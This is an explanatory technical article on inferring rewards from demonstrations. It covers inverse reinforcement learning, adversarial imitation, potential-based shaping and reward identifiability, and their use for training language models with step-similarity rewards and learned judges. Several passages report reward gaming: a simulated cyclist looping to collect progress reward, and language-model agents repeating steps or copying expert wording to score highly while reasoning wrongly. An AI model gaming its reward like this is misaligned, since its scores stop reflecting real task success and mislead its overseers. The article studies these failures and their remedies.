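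Abbeel and colleagues therefore chose the weights by hand. They compared the helicopter's flying with the pilot's to find the features that differed most, then decided how far to raise or lower the weights of those features. For the flip, they took about an hour to get a controller that could keep flipping indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it didn't do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs. The resulting controller flew repeated flips without pausing between them.

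### The most random explanation that fits

Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by taking the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's averages. *Entropy* is a measure of this randomness. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

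$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the path, $\theta$ is the list of reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes a slightly worse route.

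The program adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as likely as possible. The direction of each adjustment is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

which is the expert's average features $\tilde f$ minus the averages that the model predicts. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 trips that it had not trained on. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route based on road speeds.

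These weights applied to any pair of places on the map, whereas a recording of one trip is of little use for a trip to somewhere else. The improvement over the fastest-route rule was modest. The researchers supplied the destination in this test, so the weights captured how drivers like to travel but not where they wanted to go.

Calculating $Z(\theta)$ requires a model of where every action leads. A road map provides one, but a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects has no such model. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates $Z$ from the robot's own attempts and replaces the list of features with a neural network. The reward and the policy improve together. Finn and colleagues note that a few demonstrations of a complex task may not be enough to learn a reward that works everywhere, and that a designer can then keep the learned policy. Good performance on the task therefore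 doesn't prove that the reward would work for another robot or in another room.

### Matching what the expert does, without keeping a reward

An explicit reward may be unnecessary if the aim is only to act like the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) prove that inferring an unrestricted reward by the maximum entropy method and then training on it gives a policy that visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, aims for this match directly.

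GAIL is a form of adversarial imitation learning. The policy earns a reward such as $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output, and the discriminator keeps learning to tell the agent from the expert. The best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the agent take action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert does something three times as often as the agent, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. Once the agent matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, such a discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, because it can't teach a new agent anything. GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward.

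Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple arm-reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the simulator, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

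In the blocked corridor, a method like GAIL ignores when the person was at each place, but it still rewards the agent for spending time where the person did. Suppose the discriminator sees only positions. In the 10-second recording, the person spends a tenth of the time at each metre mark. An agent that walks to the box at half speed spends a fifth of its time at each of the first five marks, so its time overlaps with the person's by 50%. The first 10 seconds of the detour don't overlap at all, so the agent walks slowly towards the box instead of going round it. When the extra 20 seconds at the door are included, the detour overlaps by 50% and the slow walk by only 17%, so going round is the better match.

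The matcher can also copy something irrelevant. If the person had stopped halfway for a minute to answer the phone, most of the recorded time would be spent at that spot, and the agent would earn the most reward by lingering there. Like the optimal-transport reward, this comparison depends on how often things happen, not why.

### A reward that survives a change

Fu and colleagues redesigned the discriminator so that a usable reward remains after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, uses

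$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action $a$. Since the policy is already in the formula, $f$ doesn't become flat when the agent matches the expert. The function $g$ is the reward to keep. The function $h$ captures how promising each state is, so $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ is a bonus for progress.

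Separating the two matters when the surroundings change. In the corridor, a reward that depends on the state and the action could give credit for "step forward" at the 5-metre mark, because that step used to bring the person closer to the door. After the box arrives, the step leads nowhere but still earns the credit. If $g$ depends only on the state, it can't credit the step itself. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if training reaches its optimum, actions have predictable results, the states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward also depends only on the state. Without such restrictions, many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

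Their maze experiment closely resembles the blocked corridor. The demonstrations went round the left side of a wall, and the researchers then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. New agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while agents trained on rewards that also depended on the action headed towards the blocked route.

In another test, the researchers inferred a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl with its hind legs and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. GAIL's original policy scored −59, but it had no chance to practise with the altered body. The maze test is therefore the most informative comparison, because agents practised with each version of AIRL's reward and only the state-only version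 worked.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when conditions stay the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811. A reward that depends only on the state can't penalise effort, for example, so it may miss part of what shaped the expert's behaviour.

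### Natural movement without a clock

Sometimes the designer knows the goal and needs demonstrations only to show how the movement should look. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for "adversarial motion priors", give half the weight to a task reward, such as moving towards a location, and half to a style reward. The style reward comes from a discriminator that sees two consecutive states, about a thirtieth of a second apart. It learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the character, and the reward is

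$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac14 (D-1)^2\right)$$

An output of 1 earns the full reward of 1, an output of 0 earns 0.75, and an output of −1 earns nothing.

The discriminator's inputs describe the joints, the body's velocity, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. They don't include the time, a target pose or the character's location in the room. The character can therefore walk anywhere and switch from walking to punching when it reaches a target, without a program that chooses which clip to follow. Given a task reward for reaching the door, it could walk the detour naturally. But the designer would have supplied that goal, and if it were wrong, the character would still pursue it with natural movements. The same recordings can work for many tasks, though the method trains a discriminator alongside each new policy.

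Peng (2025) warns in *MimicKit*, a software package for comparing such methods, that AMP is more likely than tracking to settle on a poor solution when a motion is difficult and fast. This is probably because each pair of states covers so little time. A character that only crouches, as if preparing for a backflip, still produces plausible pairs. The discriminator can lower the reward for crouching when the character does it too often. If the character makes a movement three times as often as it occurs in the recordings, the best discriminator outputs −0.5 and the reward falls to 0.44. The lower reward discourages more crouching but gives little information about how to flip. *ADP* (2026), a later method for walking robots, scores longer windows of motion instead of single pairs.

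### Learning how to combine tracking errors

Adversarial training can also replace the hand-chosen weights in a tracking reward. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ADD that keeps the clock and the targets. At each step, the program computes the differences between the agent and the target and passes the whole list to a discriminator. The discriminator's only positive example is a list of zeros, which represents a perfect match, and its negative examples are the agent's actual errors.

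The discriminator learns which errors most clearly separate the agent from a perfect match. If the arms already follow the recording but the legs don't, it relies more on the leg errors, so reducing them raises the reward more. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift towards the harder combinations of objectives as training goes on. DeepMimic's weights and scales, by contrast, stay the same throughout.

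ADD learns how much each error should count, but it doesn't infer what the expert wanted. In the corridor, it would still compare the agent's position with the person's at each second, so the agent could still end up in front of the box.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADD copies acrobatic motions about as well as the best tracking methods, without a hand-designed reward and with far fewer settings to tune. Peng, who helped develop DeepMimic, AMP and ADD, compared all three by training a separate policy for each recorded motion. ADD gave more consistent results across motions than DeepMimic's hand-designed reward. AMP reproduced the general behaviour but followed the recordings less closely, as one would expect from a method that doesn't synchronise the policy with the recording.

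To compare the methods under the same conditions, Peng switched off the rule that ends an episode when the character's pose is too far from the target, since AMP has no target to compare with. Designers who use a hand-designed reward could normally keep that rule, which might narrow ADD's advantage. *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a newer method that needed less practice than ADD on all nine motions tested and had lower tracking errors on most of the difficult ones.

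## Can demonstrations settle what the reward is?

An inferred reward has to explain what the expert did, but many rewards can do that. A person recorded walking down a corridor to a door may have wanted to be at the door, or may have enjoyed each step towards it. The person could also have had no preferences, because if every state earns the same reward, every way of behaving is equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and a constant reward always belongs to that set.

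An algorithm can rule out a constant reward by requiring the expert to outperform other policies by some margin. When an expert walks to a door, it is much harder to determine whether they enjoy the walk or want to reach the door.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a large family of changes to a reward that never alter the best policy. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

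$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

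This technique is called *potential-based shaping*. It prevents a failure that Randløv and Alstrøm had in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. With a potential, as with the drone's gate-progress reward, looping earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe in every environment.

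### A tracking bonus that doesn't change the task

Designers often add a tracking reward to a task reward, as Peng and colleagues did for the kick and the pitch. The best policy for the sum can differ from the best policy for the task reward alone. Suppose a pitch lasts 60 control steps, perfect tracking earns 1 per step, and hitting the target earns 5. Ignoring discounting, a character that copies the recording exactly and misses earns 60. One that turns to aim earns 0.9 per step for tracking plus 5 for the hit, a total of 59, so missing is the better policy under the combined reward.

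The designer can avoid this by using the tracking score as a potential. Let $\Phi(s,t)$ be the score for being in state $s$ at time $t$, and let the bonus be

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s',t+1) - \Phi(s,t)$$

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that a potential may change over time in this way without affecting the best policy, as Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) recount in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent now gets a bonus when its tracking improves and a penalty when it gets worse. The character that copies the pitch exactly has a potential of 1 throughout, so it gets no bonus or penalty until the end, when the potential drops to zero and it loses 1. The character that aims loses 0.1 when it turns and 0.9 at the end. Both lose 1 in total, so the reward for the hit determines which is better.

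The potential has to drop to zero when the episode ends, even if it ends in a fall. Otherwise, the agent is rewarded for finishing in a recorded pose. The policy still needs the phase as an input.

A potential made from a demonstration doesn't have to depend on time. Brys and colleagues (2015) gave an action a high potential if the expert had taken it in a similar state. Suay and colleagues instead inferred a reward from the demonstrations and used that as the potential. In a maze with imperfect demonstrations, their shaped agent did worse in its first episode than an agent without shaping (−7,973 against −3,730), but its total reward over training was much better (−93,592 against −151,526). By the last episode the gap had shrunk to −166 against −223, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. This roughly matches the theory, since shaping changes how quickly the agent learns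 but not its goal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for several algorithms, shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of each action's value.

The guarantee also means that the demonstration cannot change which behaviour is best. The character that ran to the target with the ball in its hand was doing well on the task reward, and if running is the best policy without shaping, it is still the best with it. For a dance with no task reward, all policies would be equally good. The guarantee suits a demonstration that is only a hint about how to do the task, but it defeats the purpose if the designer wants the movement itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used ordinary bonuses, which lack the guarantee.

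### What perfect data leaves open

If adding a potential never changes the best behaviour, then watching the best behaviour can't reveal whether the expert's reward includes one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this leaves open for an expert who chooses somewhat randomly but favours better actions, much like the experts in Ziebart and colleagues' model. Suppose we know exactly how the environment works and the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the expert takes each action in each state. Then for any function $v$ there is exactly one reward

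$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

that produces this behaviour and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state, meaning the total the expert can expect from there on. The number $\lambda$ sets how random the expert is.

Suppose the person at the 5-metre mark steps forward 90% of the time and stands still 10%, with $\lambda = 1$. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 2.2, so stepping forward is worth 2.2 more than standing still, counting everything that follows. We can't tell from the data how much of the 2.2 comes from the step and how much from what lies ahead. In a corridor with 11 positions and three actions, the reward consists of 33 numbers. The probabilities provide only 22 independent numbers, because the three at each position must add up to 1. That leaves 11 numbers free, one for each position, and more recordings of the same corridor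 won't determine them.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which treats the expert as caring only about the next step. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly in the original corridor, but it still rewards stepping forward after someone has put a box in the way.

Two papers try to choose one reward from the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation, a rule that only one of the candidates satisfies. This makes the estimate well defined but adds no evidence about what the expert wanted. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. This method can find the true reward if the assumption is right.

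*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the result that also covers continuous states and actions, in episodes of fixed length. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by a potential, which may vary with time, and by changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches. A tracking bonus in potential form is one such difference, so no recording of an expert could show whether the expert's reward included one.

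Fu and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this works if and only if every non-constant potential changes the reward by an amount that depends on the action. The condition can fail for a walking robot that has to alternate its feet, whatever else it does. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for every left step and subtract $1/\gamma$ from the reward for every right step. After discounting, the changes for a left step and the right step that follows add up to $1 - \gamma \cdot 1/\gamma = 0$, so the robot's choices stay the same, and nobody watching could tell that the reward had changed.

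### Watching the expert in other surroundings

The most direct way to tell whether a person values a step or its destination is to change where the step leads. If the person stops stepping forward at the 5-metre mark once the box is there, they probably weren't after the step itself. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of demonstrations can determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the experts share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors, and the two settings differ enough.

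One box isn't enough to determine the reward. It changes the result of only one step, between the 5-metre and 6-metre marks, so it settles only how the values of those two positions compare. We could still change the values of the other positions, adjust the reward to match, and fit both sets of recordings.

A second discount factor affects every step at once. If the person can always stand still or step either way, the theorem's condition holds for any two different discount factors. But an experimenter can't set a pedestrian's discount factor, so moving the furniture is more practical. With real data, the settings also need to differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

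A designer may not need the exact reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee a reward that works in new environments, even if part of the reward stays unknown. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise requires only that the reward approximately preserve how one player responds to another.

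The remaining ambiguity about the reward also matters less in some uses than in others. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the expert is noisy in the way the algorithm assumes, every reward function consistent with the demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This remains true if the agent starts somewhere else, but may not if the dynamics or discount factor change. A perfect expert reveals less than a noisy one because an expert who never makes mistakes doesn't show which mistakes are worse.

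### Goals or mistakes?

So far we have assumed that we know how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and errors and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, not the reward or the planner.

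Consider the helicopter pilot who drifts east during a flip. Each of these explanations fits the recording:

- The pilot wants to flip on the spot and isn't quite able to.
- The pilot wants to make exactly these movements and does so perfectly.
- The pilot wants nothing and just happens to fly like this.
- The pilot wants to avoid these movements but always picks the worst action for that goal.

New environments can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but no number of them can resolve this one, because we can make any reward fit any behaviour by supposing that the planner has another quirk.

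The last three explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude them by preferring simple explanations, if the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the pilot's behaviour. A program that already does so needs only one more line to assign a reward of 1 for that behaviour and 0 for anything else. The sensible explanation also has to separate the pilot's intentions from the pilot's limitations, which takes more information. We can also reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse it back. The new program is barely longer, but according to it the pilot wants the opposite.

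The argument is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. But I think their main conclusion still holds, that we need some assumption about people that we can't get from watching them.

That assumption can be fairly modest. Many algorithms use a model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-term value. Skalse and Abate show that even if the real expert departs a good deal from this model, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, as long as the expert takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. We don't need to know how the expert's errors are distributed. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, however, the model can be wrong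 only about the overall amount of noise. Algorithms that assume a perfect expert don't tolerate even these departures.

Even the modest assumption fails when a mistake is consistent. If the pilot drifts east on every flip, drifting is the pilot's most frequent behavior, so the algorithm will treat it as intended. Combining several flights had the same limitation. A better model of the expert's errors can help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which more accurate models led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. It also cites Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn the model of the expert from data and had significant practical difficulties.

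### The wrong discount factor

An inference algorithm also has to assume how much the expert values later rewards. Resampling a recording can make that assumption wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert acts 30 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one second away counts for 74% of an immediate one. If someone resamples the recording to 120 steps a second and leaves the discount factor at 0.99, the algorithm assumes that a reward one second away counts for only 30%.

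Suppose a backflip takes an effort of 1 at take-off and earns a reward for landing 1.75 seconds later. The expert will jump if the landing is worth more than about 1.7. The algorithm's discount factor implies a much less patient expert, so it infers from the jump that the landing must be worth more than about 8.3. An agent that trains on a landing reward of 8.3 with the correct discount factor would accept an effort of up to 4.9 to land the flip. The error can stay hidden while the designer also trains with the wrong discount factor, because the inferred reward reproduces the expert's behaviour under that factor. As with any change in the control rate, the fix is to convert the discount factor to the new step length. The dynamics model needs converting too, because the body moves less in a shorter step.

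Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in reverse, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. However small the error, no algorithm based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

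This is a worst-case result, and for small errors the worst case is extreme. In a version of their example, an agent can go straight to a goal or stop at a midpoint on the way. We add 990 to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel. With 0.991, they make the midpoint route worse by 1, which could reverse the agent's choice. Producing that difference took rewards of about 1,000, so a designer who limits the size of the reward would exclude this case. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them. The resampling error does not require such extreme rewards, because 74% and 30% are far apart.

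Wrong assumptions about the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose an expert walks on ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally forward or diagonally backward. One reward gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell them apart from the expert's behaviour on ice. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it. If the second reward is the true one, an algorithm that wrongly assumes a dry floor could see the expert keep going right on ice and infer that going right on a dry floor is rewarded, when it is actually penalised.

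The same problem can arise when a designer infers a reward from a person's movements using a simulator of the robot's body. A crouch that saves a person effort may require extra effort from the robot, and the algorithm would then have to infer that the person wanted to crouch for its own sake.

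## How are expert trajectories turned into rewards for language models?

Worked solutions to maths problems and records of the commands a programmer ran while fixing a bug are also demonstrations. The state is everything written so far, and an action is the next piece of text. A language model can train on a demonstration by writing the next piece itself and receiving a higher reward the more closely it matches the expert's.

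The designer has to choose a way to measure how different two sentences are, because there is no physical distance between them. Many different texts can be equally good. The designer also decides where one step of a solution ends and the next begins, because a solution has no built-in time steps.

Language models more often learn from demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. The model learns to predict the expert's next *token* (a word or part of a word). *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) does not use the expert's steps and rewards only a correct final answer, so a model learns nothing from a problem it gets wrong every time.

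### Scoring each step against the expert's

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, designed a step-by-step reward for such problems. Their method, SRL, works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each expert solution as a list of numbered steps with short titles.
2. The training program turns a solution with $N$ steps into $N-1$ exercises. Each exercise shows the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, and asks for the next step.
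3. The model reasons privately for as long as it likes, then writes the step.
4. The program scores the step by its similarity to the expert's and ignores the private reasoning. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

The similarity score is

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the combined length of the two steps, and $M$ is the length of the text they share. To find $M$, the program takes the longest run that appears in both steps, then looks for more shared runs on either side of it. Identical steps score 1.

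Suppose the problem is to solve $2x + 6 = 10$ and the expert's next step is "2x = 4". If the program compares the steps character by character, three possible answers get these scores:

| Model's step | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 4 | Yes | 1 |
| 2x = 16 | No | 0.77 |
| x + 3 = 5 | Yes | 0.53 |

The last answer validly starts by dividing both sides by 2, but it scores lower than a mistake that looks like the expert's step. SRL has the model try each exercise eight times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If the attempts included only the last two answers, training would make the mistake more likely.

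Deng and colleagues found that showing the model the title of the next step improved results, possibly because a title such as "Subtract 6 from both sides" indicates which of several valid routes the expert took.

### How well did SRL work?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. They tested it on four sets of maths problems, three of which they scored in two ways. The table shows the average of the seven scores.

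| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 16.6% |
| RLVR | 24.5% |
| R³ | 26.6% |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9% |
| SRL | 27.6% |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3% |

R³ rewards only the final answer, but it starts the model near the end of the expert's solution and gradually moves the starting point back, much as Salimans and Chen did with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

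SRL's advantage over R³ may be smaller than it appears in the table. The seven scores reported for SRL average 26.9%, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong. Some scores also come from a single attempt at each of 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

SRL also filters out exercises on which all eight attempts earn nearly the same reward, since these give the model little to learn from. Without the filter, the average was 24.7%, about the same as with no training.

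The results on software were clearer. In software tasks, an action is a command that the model runs, so the trajectories are already divided into steps. Deng and colleagues trained a coding model on 5,000 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they told the model which files to repair, it fixed 14.8% of real programming issues, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B. SWE-Gym-7B is older than the trajectories used for SRL, so the two models differ in training data as well as method.

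### Successors that score tool use

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same $2M/T$ score for models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. The reward compares each piece of code and the final answer with the expert's. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 3.2% to 40.4%.

Most of that gain came from fine-tuning, which had brought the score to 38.3% before the similarity reward was used. The reward helped more on MATH500, another problem set, where the score rose from 70.4% to 84.7%. On a third set, AMC 2023, the score fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. The main results don't include a version trained from the same starting point on final answers alone, so they don't show how much the similarity score contributed.

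SRL and DeepTool both start each exercise from the expert's previous steps, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. This same lack of practice lets errors compound in behavioural cloning. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model reach its own states and samples a teacher model's next action three times in each. A program compares the tool names and inputs in the model's action with those in the teacher's, and another language model judges whether any remaining differences change the meaning. The reward is 0 if the action matches none of the teacher's three, 1 if it matches one, and up to 1.5 if it matches all three. When the teacher's actions differ, the model can be rewarded for matching any of them.

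With the stronger of two teachers, Qwen3-4B's average on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 37.7%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 35.6% to 40.0%. A separate comparison on customer-service tasks used a different teacher:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average success | Tasks completed in all four trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 37.5% | 19.2% |
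| Matching the teacher's token probabilities | 39.6% | 17.5% |
| Reward for valid actions only | 30.8% | 10.0% |
| ActionOPD | 40.0% | 14.2% |

Rewarding actions only for being valid achieved little, so the comparison with the teacher's decisions seems to account for most of the improvement. ActionOPD had the highest average, but fine-tuning produced a more consistent model. ActionOPD also needs a teacher that can answer from any state, which a fixed set of recordings can't do.

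### Learning a judge from expert answers

A designer can also train a judge to recognise expert work. In principle, such a judge could accept a good answer that shares few words with the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one with RARO, a form of adversarial imitation in which a single language model plays two roles. As the *policy*, the model answers a question. As the *critic*, it reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic receives 1 for picking correctly and about 0.5 for a tie.

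| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, general maths problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On the maths problems, the critic can check whether the two final answers agree, so RARO gets much the same information as RLVR. The poems are a better test of whether a critic can handle many good answers, but another language model, GPT-5, chose the winners, and the rewards oscillated during training.

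Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for the reasoning itself. A judge trained only to separate expert text from model text could rely on writing style, so they also train it on the model's own solutions, labelled good when the final answer matches the expert's, and on expert solutions with deliberate errors, labelled bad.

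The learned reward led to better results than fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, which gives the method an advantage over fine-tuning's single version.

### Where should a step end?

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides reasoning into blocks of tokens, and notes that earlier methods cut it at the ends of sentences or at words such as "however". In SRL, the model that rewrites the maths solutions also divides them into steps.

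Choosing a step length is similar to choosing a target interval. Short steps penalise valid departures from the expert's route, while longer steps leave more of the route to the model. In the equation example, the mistaken step scored 0.77 and the valid alternative scored 0.53. If the program compares whole solutions, the mistaken "2x = 16, x = 8" scores 0.81 and the valid "x + 3 = 5, x = 2" scores 0.76. The gap is smaller because the valid solution ends with the expert's answer.

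This analogy is imperfect. A sparse target contains no information about the motion before it, but a long written step includes the whole route to its conclusion, and all of that text affects the score. The private reasoning is more like the gap between two targets, because the reward ignores it.

No experiment here tests the analogy by changing only step length. Deng and colleagues got better results from scoring separate steps than from scoring the whole solution, but the model scored on steps also started from the expert's partial solutions. They didn't report results for steps of intermediate length.

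Fanconi and colleagues found that a learned judge usually worked better when it scored less often. They trained judges to score only the end of a solution, every 15 tokens, or every token. Scoring only the end was best in seven of the nine combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, accuracy was 85.8% with a score at the end, 78.8% with one every 15 tokens and 38.4% with one at every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

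A judge can be good at finding errors and still provide a poor training reward. In one test, the biggest drop in the judge's score was within one token of a planted error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the researchers think that scoring every token amplifies the judge's mistakes.

### Copied wording and fooled judges

A similarity score can reward matching an expert's phrasing more than reaching the correct result. If the expert writes "Subtract 6 from both sides to get 2x = 4," a model that copies the sentence but ends it with "2x = 5" scores 0.98, while one that writes only "2x = 4" scores 0.26.

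The same problem affects tool use. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, notes that clicking on element 18 instead of 19 is almost the same as text but may press a different button. Its reward first checks that the two actions are of the same type, then compares the fields that matter, such as the element or the destination. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that similarity scores against a human programmer's code were unreliable below 0.5. Setting those rewards to zero helped, and having a model judge similarity in meaning worked better than comparing the text.

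An agent can also earn similarity rewards without making progress by repeating steps that match the reference. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives credit for each part of the reference at most once and only in order, much like the checkpoints in the Atari experiment.

These remedies don't check whether the reasoning is valid. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested rewarding a model for using the same words as a reference explanation. This worked less well than rewarding it for following known links between medical facts, and the word-overlap score couldn't show whether the model had connected the ideas correctly.

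None of these experiments measures how often a model trained on step similarity copies an expert's wording while reasoning incorrectly. SRL's gains on new problems suggest that the model learned more than wording, but Deng and colleagues left comparing different similarity scores to future work. Even a score that compared meaning perfectly would reward the model for copying a teacher's mistakes, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

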